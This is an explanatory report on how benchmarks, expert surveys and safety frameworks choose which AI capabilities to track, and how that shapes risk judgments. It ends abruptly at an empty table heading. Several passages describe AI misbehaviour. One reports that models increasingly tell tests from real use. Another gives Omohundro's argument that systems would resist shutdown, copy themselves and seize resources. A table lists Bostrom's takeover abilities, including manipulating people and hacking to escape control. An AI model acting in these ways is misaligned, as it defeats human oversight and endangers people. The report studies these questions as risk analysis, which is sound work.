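# Which AI capabilities get tracked, and how the choice shapes beliefs about risk

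## What it means to track a capability

A tracked capability is an ability of AI systems that people follow over time, such as translating text, repairing software or finding security flaws. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. Nobody can follow that whole range, so researchers, companies and governments pick a few abilities to track. People who want to know how dangerous AI has become look largely at the results for those few.

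Most tracking relies on one of three instruments. In an expert survey, researchers ask specialists when machines will be able to do a task. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports such forecasts for 32 tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare current systems. A safety framework is a company's published policy linking measured capabilities to required safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

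Safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, the levels of an ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets one at the point where a model can meaningfully help people with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits to not releasing a model past that point until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. To check whether a model has reached a threshold, the company runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test for abilities that would make a specific severe harm more feasible. Many of these evaluations are effectively benchmarks, and survey respondents presumably base their expectations partly on benchmarks too, so a poor choice of task in one instrument can affect the others.

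### From a task to a judgment about risk

Judging risk from a test score takes several steps. Evaluators choose a task, measure how well a system does it, and infer a wider ability from the score. They then need a threat model, which is an account of who would use that ability, against whom, and through what sequence of events. Finally, they need to estimate how often that sequence would happen and how much damage it would do.

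In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) wrote down most of these steps in a small pilot on hacking. They took five of the 40 security puzzles in the Cybench benchmark and ranked them by how long the fastest human team had needed, from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. Their threat model was a criminal group that uses email to trick its way into a large American company, installs malware, spreads through the network and then steals or extorts. For each puzzle, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group would be to succeed at the malware step with a model's help if that puzzle were the hardest the model could reliably solve.

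Professional forecasters had put the figure at 25% without any model. The experts put it at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that had mastered the benchmark. These estimates are rough, because only seven experts answered every question, the organizers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the task, and opinions diverged widely. Still, the exercise shows where judgment enters. The puzzles have known solutions and a clear moment of success, but experts had to guess how solving them relates to producing malware that works inside a real company.

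Estimating risk takes more than a firm probability for the malware step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as the product of how often someone starts the harmful sequence, the probability that the sequence is completed, and the harm that follows. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 200 attempts a year, that one attempt in ten would get past every step other than the malware, and that each success causes $5 million in damage. At a 25% chance on the malware step, the expected damage is 200 × 0.1 × 0.25 × $5 million, or $25 million a year. At 35%, it is $35 million. The benchmark helps estimate only the malware step's probability. If better models also attracted enough criminals to double the number of attempts, the expected damage would double too, but the benchmark scores would not reflect that increase.

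The methodology paper criticizes existing safety frameworks because companies set thresholds for capabilities but not for the risk itself. The criticism is fair, though somewhat incomplete. OpenAI starts from a threat model when it writes a threshold, so it works out in advance how a capability could lead to harm and afterwards only has to measure the capability. This takes less work than making a new risk estimate for every model, but a mistake in the original reasoning carries over to every later model until someone revisits it.

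### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to guide someone through making a bioweapon but refrains. The two need to be measured differently. In the standard statistical model of testing, more ability never lowers the chance of success, whereas a tendency can lead to worse results when it is either too weak or too strong. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth $15 on average and the third $5. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, so both earn less on average than they could, even though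 both may be able to do the sum. The researchers predicted models' performance on tasks better by using capability and propensity together than by using either alone.

How much a model's propensities matter for risk depends on the threat model. If a criminal is trying to get help from a model, the main questions are whether the model has the knowledge and whether its safeguards hold. If the concern is that a model will act harmfully on its own initiative, its propensities matter as much as its capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats propensity as necessary for judging how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm. Surveys, benchmarks and frameworks have still mostly tracked capabilities, and a list of capabilities shows at best which harms have become possible.

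A measured capability also depends on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools and training to get a model's best performance. The tools often include scaffolding, which is software around the model, such as a calculator or a program that lets it run code and try again. OpenAI commits to testing with the strongest settings, the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker would look for the same advantages. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

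A model's success on a test is stronger evidence about its abilities than a failure. If a model solves a problem, and neither luck nor a memorized answer explains it, the model can solve that problem. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability. The problem has, if anything, become worse. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testing could miss a dangerous ability.

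### How the choice of task can hide an ability

An AI capability can catch people unprepared because they were tracking the wrong capabilities, because it was too weak at the time for any reasonable test to detect, or because they saw it clearly and did nothing. A better list of capabilities to track helps only in the first case. The list can be at fault in three ways.

The simplest reason a capability goes untracked is that nobody put it on the list. This can be an oversight, but it can also result from the rules for making the list. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it can name a plausible path from the capability to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, OpenAI must be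 able to measure the capability. That condition makes sense for a policy that depends on measurements, but a capability nobody has built a test for may still be dangerous. OpenAI addresses this with a second list of "research categories", for capabilities that it takes seriously but does not yet track in full.

Institutions also differ in which capabilities they leave out. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It does not include harmful manipulation among these categories, but the European Union's code of practice for AI providers lists it as one of four risks that companies must always assess, according to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University.

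An ability can also be listed as tracked when its test measures something else. Nearly every test relies on a proxy, a task that people measure because they think it indicates another ability that is harder to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems. GSM8K is meant to assess multi-step reasoning, but it measures how often a model's short answer matches the right one. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence for the claim based on it.

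The link between a benchmark and the capability it is meant to measure is often weak. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots, and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only about half of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. A proxy can mislead even when nobody has been careless. In one of their examples, mathematics contests that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's contest score is a poor guide to how it will handle large numbers. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself, which makes the problem worse.

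A wrong proxy can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a danger. A high exam score may suggest a practical skill that the system lacks. A system may also do badly on the proxy, or stop improving on it, while getting better at the ability people fear.

Lastly, even if the list names the right ability and the test uses a fair proxy, the tasks may be too easy or too hard to show change. A test in the wrong range can make steady progress look like almost any other pattern, so the problem is worth illustrating with numbers.

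### The same progress on three tests

In a hypothetical example, a system has ability *a*, a test has difficulty *b*, and the system's score is 1/(1+e^-(a-b)). The score is 50% when ability equals difficulty. It flattens out near zero when ability is far below difficulty, and near 100% when ability is far above it. The system takes an easy test, a medium one and a hard one as its ability rises in equal steps from 0 to 4.

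| Ability | Easy test (b = -2) | Middling test (b = 2) | Hard test (b = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 95% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 73% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% |

In all three columns, the system makes the same progress: its odds of success, the chance of getting a task right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, grow about 55-fold. But someone who follows only the easy test sees a system that was good from the start and has nearly stopped improving. On the hard test the system looks weak throughout, and on the middling one it improves sharply.

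A careful reader could in principle recover the progress from any column. On the easy test, errors fall from 12 in 100 to about 1 in 400. But if that test has 100 questions, the last step up in ability raises the expected score by only half a question, which is too little to distinguish from noise. Few benchmark makers check for this. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

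The hard test is the more misleading one for anyone thinking about risk. Its near-zero scores correctly show that the system cannot do those tasks yet, but they do not show how fast it is getting closer. If ability rises by another four units, the score on the hard test goes from 12% to 88%. People used to low scores would call that a sudden jump, even though ability rose no faster than before.

Real benchmarks behave enough like this for the same curve to be useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, adding a slope for each benchmark to allow for how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The paper also gives examples of benchmarks that are too hard or too easy to separate two models. OpenAI's early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics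 problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The company's much later models o1 and o3 would both score close to perfect on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On the scale fitted across all the benchmarks, the best models improved at a fairly steady 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, while one benchmark after another went from too hard to too easy.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer shows progress. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define saturation statistically, as the point where the top models' scores are indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has reached. When the top models cluster at a low score, they call it stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. They compared the top five models on each of 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation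 on 29. However, their index measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other, so some of those 29 may be cases of stagnation. Saturation is also not always a defect, because on a good test it means that the systems have learned to do the task.

Keeping the test questions secret did not seem to reduce saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to be sure. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated, as one would expect if noise contributes to saturation.

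Joining many benchmarks into one scale, as Ho and colleagues do, fixes much of the range problem, but it treats capability as a single number, which they acknowledge it is not. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also hard to estimate, and is probably overestimated, until more models do well on them. Finally, the method can't measure an ability that no benchmark tests, or one for which every benchmark uses the same poor proxy.

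## Before 2016, games and image recognition were measured

Before 2016, people judged AI progress mostly by chess, Go, Atari video games and ImageNet, a contest in naming what a photograph shows. Hardly anyone measured the abilities that writers on AI risk had singled out as dangerous, including hacking, manipulating people and designing better machines.

### Chess and Go

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. Ensmenger recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011) that Shannon liked the game because its moves and goal are sharply defined and it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. Shannon also noted that people generally think chess requires thinking. If a machine played well, they would have to either accept that machines can think or narrow what they mean by thinking.

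Other games had clear rules too, and early researchers tried checkers, Nim and Go. Ensmenger argues that researchers came to favor chess largely because of the culture around it. Players had long recorded their games in a standard notation, which gave programmers a huge amount of data that was almost ready for a computer. Tournament players also had numerical ratings, and Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, pointed out that the same scale could track machines. Chess was also prestigious. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

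Most chess programs came to use a method called minimax. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the positions at the end of each line with a formula that might, for example, count nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. Then it works backward, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. Shannon expected this brute-force search to play badly and preferred programs that, like people, examined only the promising moves. But a faster computer can search deeper without any new ideas, so minimax programs improved with every generation of hardware, and by the end of the 1960s they dominated computer chess.

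IBM's Deep Blue, which evaluated 200 million positions per second, lost 4–2 to the world champion Garry Kasparov in February 1996 and beat him 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, many people saw the rematch as a symbolic test of whether supercomputers were catching up with human intelligence, and Kasparov spoke of "something similar to an artificial intellect". Most commentators disagreed, as EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* notes, and so did Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had helped build the machine. They had in effect taken Shannon's second option. Ensmenger writes that "computers got much better at chess, but increasingly no one much cared".

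The skeptics had a good case, because the Deep Blue program could do nothing except play chess. IBM credits Deep Blue's technology with later uses in finance and drug research, but those uses drew mostly on the hardware and the methods for searching many possibilities at once.

Go took longer to master because it allows far more moves per turn, too many for brute-force search to handle. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. The Computer History Museum treats that win as a sign of the rise of deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from examples. It traces the interest in both games to the founders of AI, who ranked logic and problem-solving above social and emotional forms of intelligence. Anyone who shared that ranking had little reason to treat persuasion as a test of machine intelligence.

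### Atari games and photographs

A program that plays only chess is poor evidence of general ability. To test for broader ability, *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced free software that lets one program play hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. The software reads the score from each game, so nobody has to grade the results, and it runs at up to 100 times normal speed. Outside companies had made the games, so researchers could not have designed them to suit their own methods. Bellemare and colleagues also wanted a goal that was "attainable in a short time-frame" but would still require breakthroughs.

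"The Arcade Learning Environment", a 2012 paper, reports results for learning programs tuned on five Atari games and tested on 50 others. Across all 55, the programs beat trivial strategies, such as acting at random or repeating one action, on only 40. On the game H.E.R.O. the best program scored 6,459, compared with 6,087 for a human beginner who had never played Atari games. In 2015 a DeepMind neural network called DQN, learning from the screen image and the score, passed 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games.

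Atari games soon became the standard test in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that most publications in the field used them, and argues that a program able to play the full range of games could count as generally competent. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) credits the platform with pushing researchers toward more general programs. That seems fair if "general" means able to play many different games that have a joystick, one button and a running score.

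ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million hand-labeled photographs. From 2010, an annual contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories. Programs made five guesses per photograph, and the "top-5 error" was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error as 28.2% in 2010 and 16.4% in 2012, when a deep neural network called AlexNet won. The winning error fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organizers retired the task.

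The human error rate usually used for comparison is 5.1%, from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). It is the result of one person who had studied the categories beforehand. A second annotator got 12.0% wrong. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a machine error of 4.94%, the first published result below the human figure. However, the first annotator had labeled only 1,500 images, and the standard error for a sample of that size is about 0.6 percentage points, several times the gap between person and machine.

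The winning error at the end of that year was low enough that sampling error is no longer a good explanation for the gap between machine and human scores. But the comparison was with one person on one unusual task. Many of the human errors came from not knowing a category existed or from confusing similar ones, in a set that includes 120 kinds of dogs. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warns that its result does not show that machines are better than people at object recognition in general.

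### What writers on risk had named

The worry about powerful machines is about as old as the idea of computer chess. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to 1951, when Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) described how machines might come to outstrip people. In the passage quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Good imagines a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, which could do the same, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, though he added the condition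 that it be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm, because almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, has more resources and improves itself. He therefore expected sufficiently advanced systems to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted those tendencies. In a 2009 talk of the same name, he gave the example of a chess robot, which he said would resist being switched off, break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources unless it was carefully designed.

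No one could foresee any of this from a chess rating. Omohundro was describing propensities as well as abilities such as breaking into computers. Deep Blue could only choose chess moves, so its games provided no evidence about either.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) came closest to providing a list of abilities that someone could have turned into tests. It describes the six that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. The table follows the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, and adds the nearest well-known test of the period.

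| Ability | What the AI would use it for | Nearest test before 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence | None |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | Chess and Go, under fixed rules |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control, winning support, steering people | Contests in passing as human in conversation |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure; escaping control | DARPA's contest for automated systems |
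| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | None |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the takeover | None |

The matches in the last column are loose. A chess program does plan against an opponent, but its designers give it the rules and the goal, and it can see every piece on the board. A chatbot that passes as human for five minutes has deceived someone but hasn't persuaded them to do anything. Hacking is the best match. In 2015 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the qualifying round of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs had to find and repair software flaws without human help. These programs were specialized security tools, so their results were little evidence of whether a general AI system could learn to hack.

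### The early surveys

Surveys could have covered the abilities that no benchmark did. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence. The survey covered four milestones: passing as human in conversation (the Turing test), solving problems like a third-grader, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing humans altogether. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of the third-grade milestone by 2030, the Turing test by 2040 and Nobel-quality science by 2045. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists the median dates for a 10% and a 90% chance of passing the Turing test as 2020 and 2075.

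Respondents disagreed about which milestone would come first. One expected the Nobel milestone to be easier than the Turing test, because a machine pretending to be human would have to hide its superior abilities.

The survey asked how likely harm to humanity would be if the first machine to pass the Turing test were built by an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four of the 21 respondents put the probability above 60% in every case, and the other answers varied widely (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, 2010). The question specified who built the machine but not what it could do beyond holding a conversation.

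*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a larger survey from 2012 and 2013, which invited 549 people from four groups and got 170 responses. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Later surveys used the same term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That definition is more demanding, so the forecast dates are not directly comparable.

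| | All respondents (170) | AGI conference participants (72) | Most-cited AI researchers (29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 31% | 65% | 29% |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI (median) | 2040 | 2040 | 2050 |
| Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | 75% | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of a bad or extremely bad long-run outcome (mean) | 31% | 36% | 21% |
| Of which extremely bad, an existential catastrophe (mean) | 18% | 24% | 8% |

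*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts and that the AGI group was the largest. The objection matters more for the outcome figures than for the dates. The AGI group and the most-cited researchers gave median dates for HLMI that are ten years apart, but the AGI group's average probability of existential catastrophe is three times as high. Skeptics may also have been less likely to respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer, calling the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but got only three more answers, too few to show whether skeptics were underrepresented.

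Earlier polls also suggest that the results depended heavily on who was asked. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, 41% of respondents thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

Müller and Bostrom's survey also suggests that one benchmark result may have done little to change opinion. They sent out their questionnaire just after AlexNet's win and asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI. Respondents could choose several, and about 48% chose cognitive science and 40% neural networks. The share for neural networks may have been lower before AlexNet, but most respondents still did not choose them after its win.

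Neither survey included a question about when AI would be able to hack, manipulate people or copy itself. Respondents estimated when highly advanced AI would arrive and how likely different outcomes were, so there was no agreed way to relate chess or ImageNet scores to their estimates of harm. The 2016 expert survey at least included 32 tasks, which gave people earlier milestones to check.

### Convenience or weakness

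One explanation for the gap is that researchers measured what was convenient. All four measures could be scored automatically and easily compared with human performance, and once researchers had labeled the photographs or written the software, another test took little work. Measuring manipulation would have required human subjects and some agreement about what counts as success. Ensmenger's history supports this explanation, since many of the reasons for choosing chess over other games had nothing to do with machine intelligence.

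The other explanation is that AI systems were too weak for a test of dangerous abilities to show anything. The Atari results of 2012 make this plausible, because the programs tested could not have run a fraud or designed a weapon. Learning programs did no better than trivial strategies on 15 of the 55 games. Another program tried out moves in a perfect copy of the game before acting, but even with 100,000 simulated steps it could look only about a third of a second ahead.

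The two explanations overlap, because a convenient test is also one that current systems can partly do. Shannon wanted a problem of moderate difficulty, and Bellemare and colleagues wanted one that researchers could solve soon. Those are sensible rules for choosing a benchmark, but they leave an ability untracked until machines are fairly close to it.

The weakness of AI systems at the time is a much better explanation for why social manipulation and technology research went untracked than for why hacking did. DARPA showed that automated systems could do part of the work of hacking and that their performance could be scored. A 2014 test of social manipulation or technology research would probably have produced scores near zero, useful at the time only as a baseline for later systems.

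Writers on risk had not made testing easy either. Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, which did not help anyone recognize a system a tenth of the way there. Researchers who wanted to build general AI also struggled to measure partial progress. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) wrote in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* that the field kept failing to find a good test for it. In 2014 *Superintelligence 8* still listed metrics for specific cognitive abilities among its suggestions for future research.

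## The 2016 expert survey and its 32 tasks

In May and June 2016, about two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the previous year's NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every human task, when they could take over particular jobs, and how good or bad the result would be for humanity. They also forecast when machines would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. People could check these narrower forecasts long before human-level AI arrived, but none of the tasks is an ability that safety frameworks now treat as dangerous.

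The researchers contacted 1,634 people and got 352 responses, or 21%. That is a lower rate than Müller and Bostrom's, but the sample comes from one well-defined population instead of four different groups. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, they left the topic out of the invitation and kept the survey to 12 minutes. They also looked up a sample of people who had not responded, who averaged 4,528 citations, compared with 2,741 for respondents, and had spent longer in the field. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, which seems to understate them. But neither citations nor seniority predicted when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so the differences probably had little effect on the forecast dates.

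Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire, including four of the 32 tasks, so each task forecast is based on answers from 24 to 52 people.

### Choosing and sorting the tasks

In *Concrete AI tasks bleg*, Grace (2016) asked blog readers to suggest tasks and explained what would make a good one. Grace wanted the list to cover many subfields of AI and include both nearly solved and very hard problems. Tasks should be close to existing narrow projects, involve specific technical difficulties, and relate to large changes in the world, such as replacing all drivers. A five-kilometer race for two-legged robots qualified, but an interpretive dance contest was less suitable because it would take a broader mix of skills. None of the criteria was about danger, although dangerous abilities could have qualified under the one about large changes.

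AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording of all 32 tasks. It counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, even if no one has chosen to.

The groups and counts in this table are this report's own, because Grace and colleagues did not group the tasks. Each task is grouped by what the system has to produce, so explaining a move in a computer game counts as language. A task belongs in the last row only if succeeding at it would itself be an ability that later safety frameworks treat as dangerous. The third column counts the tasks that respondents collectively gave at least a 50% chance of being achieved within ten years.

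| Group | Tasks | Expected within ten years | Task expected last in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 7 | 5 | Beating the best Go players with no more practice than they have had (17.6 years) |
| Perception, language and music | 17 | 11 | Writing a New York Times best-seller (33 years) |
| Physical work | 3 | 2 | Winning a 5 km city race on two legs (11.8 years) |
| Programming | 2 | 2 | Writing Python code for simple algorithms (8.2 years) |
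| Science and mathematics | 3 | 0 | Proving theorems that top journals would publish (43.4 years) |
| Abilities later called dangerous | 0 | 0 | None |
| Total | 32 | 20 | |

None of the 32 tasks involves breaking into a computer. The closest is writing a program that sorts a list. None concerns biology that could help someone make a weapon, except perhaps a sample trivia question about the poison in oleander plants. Nor does any task require changing someone's mind. One task is to handle a bank's phone calls, but the system only has to do this without annoying customers more than a human operator would.

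The survey also has no task that specifies hours or days of work without human help. Research mathematics comes closest, because the system has to do it "routinely and autonomously" and choose the theorems itself.

The most likely explanation for these gaps is that the organizers wanted to chart progress toward human-level AI and chose tasks that represented the field's research, which in 2016 meant a lot of games, images and text. The weakness of AI systems at the time doesn't explain them well, because the survey included research mathematics, an ability that no system had yet and that respondents put more than four decades away. Hacking would have met most of Grace's criteria, since DARPA was already running a contest for automated hacking systems. Persuasion was a worse fit, because there was no obvious narrow project to tie it to.

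### Tasks and jobs gave dates decades apart

For the main forecast, respondents estimated when HLMI, in the strict sense that covers every task, would arrive. Some named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, and others gave its chance of arriving by fixed dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the probabilities for each year. The resulting group forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45, or by about 2061.

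Respondents disagreed a lot, which the average doesn't show. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia collectively expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74.

Another group instead forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers. They then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, and forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their collective forecast put the probability of FAOL at 50% only after 122 years.

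These two answers contradict each other. Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, but respondents put FAOL 77 years later. The simple medians that AI Impacts reports, without curve fitting, show the same contradiction.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
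| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| Full automation of labor | 90 | 0.01% |
| HLMI | 40 | 10% |

The AI researcher row is closest to what a modern safety framework tracks, because automated AI research could speed up all other AI progress. Respondents expected this job to be automated ten years after HLMI, although HLMI by definition includes everything an AI researcher does. They knew the job firsthand, but their forecasts for it were still inconsistent with their colleagues' forecasts for HLMI.

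The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. People who have just thought about surgeons and then about a job that will be among the last to be automated have hard cases fresh in their minds. Someone asked about "every task" may picture something vaguer and easier. AI Impacts' *some survey results* adds that nobody knows whether the forecasts for the 32 tasks behave more like the HLMI answers or the occupation answers. It also warns against comparing tasks with similar-sounding jobs. AI should be able to prove a publishable theorem before it can replace a mathematician, who does other things as well.

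Forecasts even depended on whether respondents named a year or a probability. The median respondent who named a year expected an even chance that AI could write a good high-school history essay within 7 years. Among those who gave the probability of this happening within ten years, the median was only 25%. AI Impacts says the second wording consistently produced later forecasts. Levermore (2023) disagrees in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, reporting that in a sample of ten tasks, the second wording gave later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier forecasts for two.

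The word "every" also makes these definitions much harder to meet. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks humans are paid to do. The median respondent gave an even chance of AI being able to do 90% of them within 25 years and 99% within 50, so going from 90% to 99% was expected to take as long as reaching 90%. A society in which machines can do 90% of paid tasks would presumably have most of the problems people associate with HLMI, including the dangerous ones.

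### What the dates reveal about risk

The survey asked about risk separately from when HLMI would arrive. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answers were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad, such as human extinction. They do not add up to 100% because each is a separate median. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given existential catastrophe a mean probability of 18%. A few very high answers can raise a mean much more than a median, so the 5% median does not show that concern had fallen.

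Estimating the risk within some period requires combining the 5% with a forecast of when HLMI will arrive. Using the median HLMI answer, the chance that HLMI arrives within 20 years and then turns out extremely badly is 10% × 5%, or 1 in 200. Using the answer for full automation of labor, it is 0.01% × 5%, or 1 in 200,000. This calculation is crude, since it multiplies medians from different people and treats the two milestones as the same. But the thousandfold difference comes entirely from how the question was worded, not from how dangerous anyone thought AI was.

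A timeline is therefore weak evidence about risk unless the wording stays fixed. Even a perfectly worded HLMI forecast would miss much of the risk, because a criminal can use an AI system to break into a hospital's computers decades before machines can do everything else.

Respondents did take some risk arguments seriously. Grace and colleagues showed them a summary by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued, much as Omohundro had, that a capable system with slightly wrong goals would protect itself and acquire resources. About 70% thought this argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. The median respondent saw a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI. The survey therefore measured opinions about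 a dangerous propensity and explosive progress, but none of the 32 tasks would have provided early evidence of either.

A follow-up survey in 2019 suggests that news about individual tasks hardly affected the larger forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compares its results with the 2016 answers, reanalyzed using the same method. The forecast date for an AI-written best-seller moved from 2059 to 2034, possibly because of advances in language models. The HLMI date barely moved, from 2058 to 2060, even though the 2019 definition was easier to meet, requiring machines only to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The median estimate for the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, lower than in 2016.

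Zhang and colleagues also contacted the original respondents again. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the collective forecast for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people the change could be due to chance. One would not expect any of these results if researchers had treated faster progress in language as a sign that HLMI, or danger, was closer. AI Impacts repeated its own survey in 2022 and 2023, after language models had improved much further.

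### How the task forecasts turned out

Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had become feasible by early 2023, compared with about 9 implied by the forecasts. The forecasts' Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, was 0.19, later corrected to 0.21. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25. The experts did somewhat better than that, but the set of tasks was small and deciding whether each was feasible took some judgment. Levermore also rounded many of the experts' probabilities down, which probably made the score worse than it should have been.

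The total was about right, but AI had progressed faster than expected in writing text and code and more slowly in games and robotics. The five tasks below show how large the errors were in each direction by 2026. The forecasts combine answers from both ways of asking.

| Task | Year of a 50% chance | Outcome |
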